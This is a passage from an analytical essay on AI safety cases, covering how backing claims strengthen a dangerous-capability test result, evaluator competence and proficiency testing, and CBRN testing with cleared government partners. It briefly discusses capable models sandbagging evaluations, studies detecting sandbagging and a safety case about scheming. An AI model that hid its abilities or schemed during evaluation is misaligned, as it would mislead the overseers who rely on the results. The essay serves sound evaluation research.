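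Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give part of the job to a separate "validator", which a government body or an accredited third party would use. It would verify that the evidence is authentic and could also check alignment with standards such as ISO 42001. The authenticity check bears on a particular result, but alignment with standards is a general claim about the organisation and needs the same rewording as any other general claim.

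Google DeepMind has published a case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, based mainly on the model's test results. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that such results are insufficient without assurance about the developer's processes and organisation.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a different complaint, that safety cases for AI alignment are rarely used to manage risk throughout a system's life. If backing claims include a checkpoint and a date, readers can at least tell when they no longer cover the current model. If the developer trains Larch further in June and releases checkpoint 0630, the five claims about 0412 remain true, but the developer needs either a new test or an argument that the old score still applies.

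## How much confidence backing can add to a test result

A reader who accepts the five backing claims about Larch should trust its score of 1 out of 20 more than a reader who doubts them. Elementary probability gives an idea of how much more. Nobody has measured the numbers below for a real test, so they only illustrate how the calculation works.

### An illustrative calculation

Call an evaluation *sound* if the testers ran it properly, on the right model, with enough effort to draw out what the model can do. Let s be the probability that it was sound, as the reader judges it after seeing the backing. The calculation needs three assumptions:

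- If the evaluation was sound, a model that has the dangerous capability still scores below the threshold 5% of the time. This is the test's miss rate.
- If the evaluation was not sound, such a model scores below the threshold 90% of the time.
- A model that lacks the capability always scores below the threshold.

Overall, a capable model gets a low score with probability 0.05s + 0.9(1 − s), and an incapable model gets one with probability 1. A low score is therefore 1/(0.05s + 0.9(1 − s)) times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one. By Bayes' theorem, this ratio multiplies the reader's earlier odds that the model is incapable.

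With s = 0.9, for example, a capable model scores low with probability 0.045 + 0.09 = 0.135, so the ratio is 1/0.135, or about 7.4. A reader who started at even odds now puts the odds of inability at 7.4 to 1, or 88%. The last column of the table is for a more worried reader, who started out only 20% confident that the model lacked the capability.

| Probability that the evaluation was sound (s) | Chance that a capable model scores low | Ratio in favour of inability | Belief in inability, starting from 50% | Belief in inability, starting from 20% |
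|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 2.1 | 68% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 13.5% | 7.4 | 88% | 65% |
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 95% | 83% |
| Any value, but no test result | – | 1 | 50% | 20% |

Bloomfield (2024) uses an equation of the same form for the failure rate of safety software. He multiplies the required rate by the confidence that the software meets it, and adds a worst-case rate multiplied by the remaining doubt.

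Backing raises the weight of the result. Increasing s, the probability that the evaluation was sound, from 0.5 to 0.9 more than triples the ratio, and increasing it from 0.9 to 1 nearly triples it again. The last step matters so much because an unsound evaluation almost always misses a capable model. At s = 0.9, the 10% chance that the evaluation was unsound accounts for two thirds of the chance of a miss.

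Backing cannot push the ratio above 20, however, because even a perfectly sound evaluation misses one capable model in twenty. Only a better test can raise that ceiling, and it also needs good backing to help much. If the developer cut the miss rate from 5% to 1%, the ceiling would rise to 100, but at s = 0.9 the ratio would rise only from 7.4 to about 10. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) describes the limit more generally. He notes that "confidence claims", his name for additions that strengthen the justification for a step in an argument, do not turn an uncertain step into a proof.

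Without a test result, the value of s does not affect the reader's belief about whether the model has the capability. As the last row shows, even a reader who is certain that the team would have run a sound evaluation keeps the belief they started with. The value of s would also make no difference after a high score, because under the third assumption an incapable model never gets one. The reader would then know that the model has the capability, even if the team had worked carelessly.

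The reader should estimate s, the chance that the evaluation would draw out the model's ability, assuming the model is capable. A team may have an excellent record of testing weak models, but weak models have few capabilities to hide. If a capable model might sandbag, s is lower than that record suggests, and the reader should use the lower figure.

### Ten failures in a row

Good process does not remove sampling error either. Suppose the testers run Larch ten times on one exercise and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 5% when p is 26%. Ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker whose model succeeds 26% of the time would have a 95% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

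The upper bound on the model's success rate depends on the runs being independent and on the testers reporting all of them. Backing can show both, but it cannot lower the bound. The testers would need 59 runs without a success to lower it to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

The score of 1 out of 20 has a similar margin. If the exercises are a random sample of tasks of their kind, the score is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22% by the same standard, not far below the developer's threshold of 5 out of 20, or 25%.

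Aviation has a harder version of this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about 50%. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years to show that an airliner's software meets the required rate of one critical failure in a billion hours. Engineers get around this because understanding the software's design gives them reasons to trust it before they test it. If they are already 95% confident that it contains no critical faults, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely.

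If an AI model fails all ten runs of a test, the chance that it will succeed at least once in the next ten is similarly about even, unless the reader has a separate reason to believe that the model lacks the ability. Backing for the test concerns only the testing, so it does not provide such a reason.

### How safety engineers assess confidence

In practice, engineers seldom assess a safety case by calculating one number. In Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), assessors first check that the claims at each step imply the claim above them. They also search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and judge whether those that remain pose an acceptable risk. They want the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. They attach probabilities only once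 the logic holds, and Bloomfield and Rushby treat these as secondary. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), by the same pair, argues that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

The method separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". In the Larch example, the measured claim is that the model solved 1 of 20 exercises, and the useful claim is that it lacks the capability. To judge how strongly the measured claim supports the useful one, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using several measures of the weight of evidence. One, from I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the ratio in the table above. Another, from John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the ratio of the reader's belief after the evidence to their belief before it.

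Good's measure is a better guide than Keynes's to what backing adds, because it does not depend on how confident the reader was at the start. At s = 0.9, starting from even odds, Keynes's measure is 0.25 in base-10 logarithms. Bloomfield and Rushby call a value of 0.26 "rather lukewarm", but from even odds this measure cannot exceed 0.30, since belief can at most double. Perfect backing would raise Keynes's measure only to 0.28, while Good's would rise from 0.87 to 1.30.

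Bloomfield and Rushby also show that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely given the first piece alone, but likely if the claim were also true. Another run of Cyber-20 therefore adds little if it uses the same set-up or an evaluator with the same faults as the first evaluator, while a low score after fine-tuning adds more.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, worked through an example much like the calculation above. A program has to pass tests, but the *test oracle*, which decides whether each output is correct, may be wrong. With the numbers they chose, a faulty program passes 33% of the time. When they also require evidence that the specification is easy to test against, which makes a reliable oracle more likely, the figure falls to 13%.

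Adding backing as evidence raises the ratio in favour of a correct program from about 3 to about 7.5. The probability that a program which passed is correct rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%, because the example starts with high confidence in the program. The chance of having accepted a bad program falls by about 70%, but a developer with similar confidence in its model might still conclude that backing is hardly worth the effort.

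### Why credible numbers are hard to obtain

In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in part of the cyber template. They chose the fragment supporting the claim that the developer can detect a novel type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Seven components of this fragment need a probability. With their example inputs, one method of combining the probabilities gave 20% confidence in the fragment, and a more cautious method gave 0%. Reaching 95% would require about 99.3% for each component, and the fragment is only a small part of the whole case.

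Some of this pessimism came from the two methods used, multiplying the probabilities and adding up the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use, because both take little account of why an argument has several parts. For instance, checking the same thing by two different methods should raise confidence, but multiplying their probabilities lowers it. When they reworked this fragment, however, they found that multiplication was correct, because detecting the attack, revising the safety case and removing the model all have to succeed in turn. Their answer was about 22%.

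The same applies to the five backing claims about Larch if the test is sound only when all of them are true. A reader who is 90% confident in each claim and treats them as independent should set s at 0.59. If the reader makes no assumption about independence, s could be as low as 0.5. The ratio in favour of inability is then only between 2.1 and 2.5. To reach s = 0.9, the reader would need about 98% confidence in each claim. This calculation is somewhat too harsh, since a false claim does not always ruin a test.

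Even with the right formula, someone has to supply the inputs. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case with confidence in a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are right 19 times in 20. Her record justifies 95% confidence. An evaluation team has few comparable records, because it seldom learns whether a model that scored low had the capability after all. Some inputs are forecasts about people, such as whether executives would take a profitable model offline. Barrett and colleagues add that Assurance 2.0 does not specify how experts should set their probabilities or how much weight of evidence is enough.

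Practitioners are also wary of numerical methods. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 people. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of them viewed such methods negatively and only one positively. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 of these methods and found that each could give implausible results after changes to its inventors' own examples. Barrett and colleagues worked with a template, but outside reviewers have since tried to weigh the evidence in a real case, Google DeepMind's case about scheming.

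A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A reader might set s at 0.5 because they know nothing about the test team, or because auditors found that 5 of the team's last 10 evaluations were unsound. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With their usual settings, a reader who knows nothing about the team has an uncertainty of 1, while a reader with the audit results has a belief of 0.42, a disbelief of 0.42 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method still requires judgment. For every step, the assessor must state what to believe about the conclusion if the premise is true and if it is false, much as the calculation above needed both the 5% and the 90%.

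### What survives if the inputs are guesses

A fair objection is that the 5%, the 90% and s are all guesses, and that doing arithmetic with them only makes them seem more reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. But verbal estimates can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure.

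The pattern does not depend on these particular guesses. Suppose a sound evaluation misses 20% of capable models instead of 5%, and an unsound one misses 70% instead of 90%. With s = 0.5, the ratio is 2.2, which takes a reader from even odds to 69%. With s = 0.9 it is 4, or 80%, and with s = 1 it is 5, or 83%. Backing still raises the weight of the result, the miss rate of a sound evaluation still limits that weight, and a reader without a result still has only their starting belief. Backing adds weight whenever an unsound evaluation misses capable models more often than a sound one does, which is almost true by definition.

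The size of the increase depends on the values chosen. In the first set, going from s = 0.9 to certainty nearly triples the ratio, so another audit of the test could be worth paying for. In the second, it raises the ratio by only a quarter, and the developer would do better to improve the test. Bloomfield and Rushby defend their own invented inputs on similar grounds, since trying different values shows which parts of an argument matter most. They had also warned in 2024 that the absolute values "carry little significance". A developer can use the calculation to decide what to examine next, but it would be a mistake to tell a regulator that its model is 88% certain to be incapable.

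## Evaluator competence

The Larch evaluation is more likely to have been sound if the people who ran Cyber-20 knew what they were doing. A team that cannot set up an AI agent properly will get low scores from every model, including a dangerous one.

### Competence at a particular test

Competence is the ability to do a given task correctly, so a team can be competent at one test and not at another. Cyber-20 calls for four kinds of knowledge:

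- *The threat.* Someone has to know where novice attackers get stuck, and be able to see from a transcript that a failed attempt was one step from success.
- *Test design.* Someone has to check that each exercise is solvable in the set-up provided and that the grading program accepts every correct answer.
- *Running AI agents.* Someone has to notice that the model ran out of working memory halfway through a task, or that the harness ignored its commands because of their format.
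- *Statistics.* Someone has to know how little 20 exercises can establish.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, similarly divides the competence of safety engineers into five separate quantities. An engineer may know a safety standard by heart but understand the system too poorly to recognise a new way for it to fail. Teams can cover such gaps by combining people. The competence claim for Larch should therefore be about everyone on duty from 4 to 8 May, since a brilliant hacker does not make up for a harness that nobody on the team knew how to debug.

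### Credentials and demonstrated performance

A developer can support this claim with credentials, such as degrees, years of experience and past employers. It can also cite demonstrated performance, meaning correct results on *reference items*, which are tasks, transcripts or models with a known right answer.

Demonstrated performance is usually better evidence of competence than credentials, because incompetent teams find it harder to produce. Suppose that 95% of competent cyber evaluation teams include someone with a relevant doctorate, but so do 80% of incompetent ones. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a team is competent should be only 54% confident after learning about the doctorate. If 90% of competent teams would get the right result on a reference model, but only 30% of incompetent ones would, a correct result should instead raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 75%.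 These numbers are invented, but the first pair is plausible in a field where most people have impressive CVs.

Credentials also tend to cover a broader subject than the task. Someone could hold the AI testing certificate in ISTQB's *Certified Tester* scheme without ever having run a cyber agent. Its syllabus runs from machine-learning basics to testing large language models, and ISTQB recommends it partly to project managers and IT directors who want a general understanding.

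Credentials can be useful because reference items cover only problems that somebody has already thought of. Long experience may help an evaluator notice a new failure that no reference item resembles. Credentials also matter more where realistic reference items would be too dangerous to circulate, as in some CBRN testing. But for the ordinary failures that produce a false low score, such as broken tools and misread transcripts, there is little reason to rely on credentials when the developer could test the evaluators directly.

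### Test pilots and laboratories

Under *RA 2370* (2026), the UK Military Aviation Authority regulates the people who test military aircraft. The stated reasons are that test flights can be more dangerous than routine ones and that flawed test evidence can damage the safety case that later relies on it. Those in charge of testing should bear in mind that the later use of the evidence may put more lives at risk than the flight itself.

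Under the rules, only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" may design, plan, supervise or conduct a test. They should have experience managing test programmes, planning tests, interpreting the data, and working with the system under test and the relevant test techniques. Their organisation should record their training and how recently they have practised. The minimum qualification depends on the type of test. A developmental test that takes a crewed aircraft beyond its existing limits needs a pilot from the top class of test pilot course, while aircrew with a less advanced qualification may carry out an operational test.

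This system relies mostly on credentials, but the credentials are partly based on performance. Even the course for evaluator aircrew must include live flying. An organisation that accepts a test pilot qualification from a school other than the UK's Empire Test Pilots' School must provide its own justification and cannot reuse another organisation's. AI evaluation has no established school of this kind, so an evaluator's CV is harder to interpret.

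*RA 2370* also allows less qualified people to run exploratory trials if the reports are clearly marked "non-evidential" and nobody uses them to argue that an aircraft is safe. AI developers could adopt the same rule for quick internal tests, which are useful for research but tend to reappear later as evidence.

Testing laboratories put more weight on performance. Under the standard ISO/IEC 17025, an outside body accredits a laboratory as competent to carry out specified kinds of test. This accreditation bears more directly on a particular result than an ISO 42001 certificate does. Accredited laboratories also take part in *proficiency testing*, which ILAC (2024), the global association for laboratory accreditation, defines as evaluating participants against pre-established criteria by comparing results between laboratories. An organiser might send portions of one water sample to thirty laboratories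 and check which report the right amount of lead. The measurement institute VSL points out in *Why Proficiency Testing Is Essential in a Data-Driven World* that such comparisons can reveal systematic errors and drift over time that a laboratory may miss when repeating its own work.

ILAC requires a laboratory to take part in proficiency testing when a suitable scheme is available and the laboratory's risk assessment shows a need for it. If the laboratory does badly, its accreditor checks that it promptly corrected the problem. If no suitable scheme exists, the laboratory has to justify another method of checking its results, and the accreditor has to verify that the method works. A scheme is suitable only if it resembles the laboratory's real work or covers an important part of it. Good results on multiple-choice biology tests would therefore be little evidence that a team can run cyber agents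 competently.

### What a proficiency test for AI evaluators would involve

An organiser could give several teams the same reference models and ask each team to measure the models' ability on a fresh set of cyber exercises. At least one model would have to be good at the exercises, because if all of them were weak, a team with a broken harness would report low scores and still pass.

The organiser of a water test knows how much lead is in the sample because it put the lead there. An organiser has more difficulty knowing what a model can do, because earlier tests give only a lower bound. Suppose the best earlier attempt got a reference model to solve 12 of 20 exercises, and three teams now report scores of 4, 11 and 15. The team with 4 has clearly failed. The team with 15 may have left a loophole, or it may be better than anyone who tested the model before. The organiser would have to read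 the transcripts to find out, and if the 15 was genuine, it would become the new reference value.

Planted faults avoid this difficulty. The organiser could damage a working copy of Cyber-20, for example by adding a tool that fails to start, a grader that rejects correct answers followed by a space, or a log from the wrong checkpoint. The organiser should also include some undamaged runs, so that a team cannot pass by reporting a fault in every run. Individual graders could take a shorter test on transcripts with known outcomes. The ISO guide *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* already covers tests of individuals and of qualitative judgments.

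A pass would still leave considerable doubt. If a team finds all of 20 planted faults, and the faults are a random sample of their kind, its true detection rate is at least 86% at the 95% confidence level, so it could still be missing one fault in seven. Teams may also try harder, or send their best people, when they know they are being tested. An organiser could avoid this by hiding reference items in a team's ordinary work. That is easy with transcripts but harder with whole models, which evaluators may recognise from their style.

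### Existing schemes

No public scheme appears to test evaluators of frontier models in this way. Taylor and colleagues' auditing game had the right form, since the organisers knew which models were sandbagging, but they ran it to study detection methods, not to qualify a team for later work.

The nearest scheme, in Singapore, accredits firms that test generative AI applications in fields such as healthcare and finance. The government announced it in May 2026, as EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported, and the AI Verify Foundation has since launched it and accredited the first firms. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors compare the specific testing services a firm claims to offer with published guidelines and review its finances and track record. Accreditation lasts 12 months. The foundation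 requires evidence of technical competence, but its public description of the scheme does not mention reference models or planted faults.

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an evaluation programme with blind test data, but it tests models, not evaluators. Outside researchers supply unpublished datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST, as a neutral host, runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, these first tests concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, and good results on them should not be expected to carry over to new tasks.

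Blind data mainly guards against contamination, which inflates scores and so does little to weaken an inability argument. The arrangement could still be useful for proficiency testing if several teams submitted the same model, each with its own harness, to the same hidden tasks. Differences between the scores would then come largely from the teams.

### What the AI institutes ask of evaluators

Also in July 2026, the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union completed their first joint guidance for third-party evaluators, *Best Practice*, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Best Practice* asks evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure and, where possible, to calculate how many test items they need. It also asks them to keep full logs, with the model version and all settings, and to read transcripts, particularly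 those of failed runs. It sets no qualifications for evaluators and does not ask them to pass a proficiency test.

Evaluators need judgment to follow the guidance well, for example when applying its advice on data. The network calls adjusting prompts on the items used for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustment and the rest for the final score. For Cyber-20, that would leave 4 to 6 exercises for the final score, and a model that failed all of 5 exercises could still have a true success rate of up to 45%. The network adds that the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentages, so a competent team would adjust its prompts on other exercises and keep all 20 for the final score.

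Adjusting prompts on the final test items is a less serious mistake when evaluators are arguing that a model lacks a capability than when they are comparing products. The adjustments usually raise the score, so a model that still solves only one item has failed under favourable conditions. A reviewer working from a checklist might reject the result because of the adjustments, although making none would have been a more dangerous mistake.

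The closest thing to a proficiency test in the guidance is comparing the evaluator's early results with scores that the developer or others have published. A large discrepancy may show that the evaluator's set-up is faulty. Agreement is less informative, because the developer may have underestimated the model too. An unreleased model like Larch has no published scores, so its testers would have to make the comparison on an older model.

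The guidance covers only automated tests in which the model answers questions. It excludes tests of AI agents, assessments that need domain experts, and human uplift studies, although the network says many of its practices also apply to agents. Of the four kinds of knowledge that Cyber-20 requires, the guidance therefore deals mainly with test design and statistics. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give particular attention to agents next.

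### When AI does part of the evaluator's work

Evaluators increasingly use language models to grade answers and to search transcripts for refusals or cheating. The network accepts this if evaluators check the model's output against human judgments on a representative sample. When the tested model scores low, such a sample can mislead. A program that labelled every Larch transcript a failure would agree with a perfect human grader on 19 of 20 but miss the only success. The sample therefore also needs extra transcripts in which a model succeeded or came close.

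Siddique is more concerned with how such a tool affects the person using it. Someone who starts from an AI's analysis tends to think in its categories, spend most of their time checking its findings, and doubt any problem they find that the AI did not. Managers who see how fast the AI works may also cut the time for review. Siddique calls the resulting loss of human insight the "competence shadow".

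The paper is about hazard analysis, where engineers try to list everything that could go wrong with a system. In its main example, a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and an AI finds 65%. If the person reviews the AI's list, they find only 68%. If the person makes a list first and then asks the AI what is missing, they find 90%. When three people and the AI work separately and combine their lists, they find 88%.

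These percentages come from a formula with illustrative inputs, as Siddique acknowledges, and nobody has measured those inputs in safety engineering. The comparison also favours separate work, because it assumes that three people work separately but only one reviews the AI's list. With three reviewers, the formula gives about 73% for reviewing the list, which is still the worst of the options. Siddique also mistakenly states that reviewing the AI's list would be no worse than working alone if the AI found 74% of the hazards by itself, but the formula gives about 84%. Better evidence for the general worry comes from a field experiment that Siddique cites, in which AI assistance lowered consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability.

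The argument about trust does not need exact numbers. Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical even if one records careful human reasoning and the other records an AI's suggestions that someone accepted without looking further. With Larch, two reviewers might likewise each sign a note confirming 19 failures, one after reading every transcript before opening the AI's report, and the other after reading the report and skimming the transcripts. The first note deserves more trust, but only a record of how the reviewers worked would show the difference. Siddique recommends that assessors ask how people and AI divided each part of the work, whether the AI is good enough for its part, and where the findings originally came from.

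AI evaluations also allow a more direct check. Siddique argues that safety engineering is hard to benchmark because experts can legitimately disagree about hazards. In a capture-the-flag exercise, however, the model either finds the flag or does not, so the developer could add a few transcripts with known successes and near misses to the Cyber-20 set before the review begins. A reviewer who relied on a poor AI report would probably miss some of them, even if the signed note looked convincing.

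## Domain experts and cleared government partners in CBRN testing

A program can check whether a model found the flag in a cyber exercise, but in a test about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, often only a specialist can tell whether the model's answer would work. Some of these specialists may not be allowed to tell the developer.

### What specialists add to a test

Attempts to make such weapons tend to fail at a few difficult steps, and specialists know which ones. Suppose Larch's developer also gives it 20 chemistry tasks and it solves 1. If the 19 failures are on steps that a novice could look up or pay someone else to do, and the one success is on the step where nearly everyone fails, then 1 out of 20 is an alarming result. Nobody without experience in the field would see this from the score. SecureBio, which writes biology tests for AI developers, describes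 its work in 2025 as moving beyond testing whether a model knows biology, towards testing whether it meaningfully expands someone's ability to do harm.

Specialists also judge the answers. A grader who doesn't know the subject may score a fluent laboratory protocol above a clumsy one that works, even if one wrong quantity makes the fluent one useless. When the results are used to argue that a model lacks a capability, the worse mistake is to mark an unfamiliar but workable approach as a failure.

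The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic used outside graders. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. The institute compared seven developers and found a human uplift trial only at Anthropic.

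Finally, a specialist can recognise what is already public. A software engineer may be shocked by an answer that a chemist knows from an undergraduate textbook. But because the chemist knows where to look, she may overestimate how easily a novice could find the same information. Her opinion that "anyone could find this" needs checking against what novices actually find.

### Why some tests need a security clearance

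Anthropic says nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private company has difficulty assessing the risk alone. Writing a test of weapons design requires knowing which problems a real designer must solve, and grading it requires knowing the solutions. The answer key would be secret, and a transcript might be too if the model guessed correctly. A grader without a clearance could not recognize a correct guess.

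Secrecy is less of an obstacle in biology because much of the relevant science is in open journals. Specialists without clearances can therefore write and grade a large part of a biological test. Governments can add what they know about past weapons programmes and about what particular groups are trying to do. That knowledge helps mainly with choosing tasks and deciding which attackers to worry about.

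Cleared partners, meaning government bodies or people authorised to use classified information, can supply some direct evidence that a developer cannot produce. They can also back up the developer's own tests, for instance by confirming that the questions cover the right steps.

### What the partners have tested and published

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later tests would cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic had not disclosed any of the findings when Firstpost covered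 the pilot.

The collaboration did produce detailed figures on a classifier, a program that labels conversations. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall.

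Those figures are consistent only if nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. With 300 prompts, for example, about 80 would have been benign, and a classifier with a true false alarm rate of nearly 4% could still raise no false alarms on 80 prompts. On real conversations, the classifier did wrongly flag some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East.

An outsider can work this out because Anthropic published the numbers. But the classifier is a safeguard, and its accuracy doesn't show whether Claude could help someone design a weapon. Much less has been published on that question. Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5 has less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks and about ten pages of biological results.

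For other risks, the main US partner is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, as an inability argument requires. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement did not name the models tested or give any results.

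Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both cover biological red-teaming with CAISI, in less than a page each. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 4.5, but Anthropic describes that work outside the card's CBRN chapter. The Department of Energy's national laboratories helped develop the nuclear classifier. Anthropic has also rolled out Claude at one of them, Lawrence Livermore, so the department is a customer as well as a tester.

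Specialist groups can be more open, since most of what they know is not secret. *SecureBio*, a page of public notes on Anthropic's evaluations, records that SecureBio built long virology tasks with the firms Deloitte and Signature Science. These tasks require a model to plan a complex process from start to finish. SecureBio also assesses models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and has published the principles it follows. Ackerman and colleagues (2025), from the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, described a pilot of their benchmark for bacterial threats.

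In October 2026, the testing company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts compiled 600 dual-use questions, which test knowledge that could serve good or harmful ends, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored about 67%. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dual-use. Scale hopes to learn how much the models help novices, but the benchmark cannot measure this uplift without human participants.

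### Findings that readers cannot check

Suppose the NNSA tested Larch and announced only that it had "no concerns". A sceptical reader could not get answers to the questions raised earlier about the 1 out of 20 result, because the tasks, threshold, effort and transcripts would all be secret. The reader would have to decide how far to trust the NNSA.

Modest doubts about an institution can remove much of the value of a good test. In the earlier calculation, which assumed a 90% chance that the evaluation was sound, a low score was 7.4 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one. If there is also a 10% chance that the agency would have announced "no concerns" whatever it found, because of political pressure or a careless summary, a capable model gets that announcement with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.135, or about 0.22, and the ratio falls to 4.5. If the chance is 30%, the ratio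 falls to 2.5. These inputs, like the earlier ones, are invented.

Silence is even harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell a clean result from a dangerous one that an agency reported privately to the developer.

Institutions also change. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the center has stopped publishing its assessments, has no permanent director and has staff who informally report to the White House. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

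None of this makes any particular finding wrong. But a reader who trusted CAISI in May 2026 cannot assume that a classified finding from the following winter deserves the same trust, just as a test of Larch checkpoint 0412 does not cover checkpoint 0630.

### Partial remedies

The easiest remedy is an unclassified summary. The NNSA's list of warning signs shows that an agency can rewrite useful material at a lower level of classification. A summary of a test result could include the checkpoint, the dates, the safeguards that were turned off, the number of specialists and hours, the kind of attacker the specialists had in mind, and any disagreement among them.

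A later inspection could refute a claim like "Six weapons designers spent 200 hours with Larch checkpoint 0412, without safeguards, and none of them saw help beyond a graduate textbook," whereas "No concerns" is too vague to refute. Specific wording makes a careless summary less likely, but it offers little protection against a dishonest one, because the agency that ran the test would also write the summary.

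A second cleared reviewer offers more assurance, because someone else sees the evidence. METR has done something similar with commercially confidential material. In March 2026, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and also reviewed the redactions in the public version. In May, METR (2026) used non-public material to review Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Neither review concerned CBRN weapons, but the second shows why such reviewers are useful, because readers have more reason to take a reviewer's agreement seriously if that reviewer sometimes disagrees in public.

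The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, into classified testing of cyber capabilities as outside assessors. Under a 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for identifying the most capable models and decides which models meet it. The paper criticises this arrangement because nobody outside has the standing and expertise to catch errors. The research centres have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

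An independent second review would be harder to arrange for nuclear weapons. The NNSA and its laboratories employ many of the people who know enough to review a test in this area, so the second reviewer might well have the same employer as the first.

The remaining option is to publish the method and withhold the test items. Readers can learn how many questions DualChem has, who wrote and checked them, and how other models scored, but they can't see the questions. Withholding the questions also keeps them out of training data, as in NIST's evaluation programme. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI has worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods might one day let an agency test a secret model with secret questions without either side handing over its material.

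The other models' scores help readers interpret a new model's score. If 30 models have taken the test and the best got 67%, a score of 10% is unlikely to mean that the questions were impossible or the grader was broken. Readers still cannot judge whether the questions cover the steps that matter. In chemistry and biology, the developer could help by publishing a list of topics. In weapons design, the list itself might be secret, so the best available option is probably a specific summary and a second cleared reviewer.

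### Expert judgement and a laboratory trial

Specialists who grade a model usually read text, but making a weapon takes physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is the best public check on whether good text leads to good laboratory work. In this randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, one group with AI models from mid-2025 and the other with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

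Hong and colleagues registered their trial plan in advance, fixed the statistical analysis before learning who had been in which group, and used independent adjudicators to judge success. The few earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants or covered only a short period.

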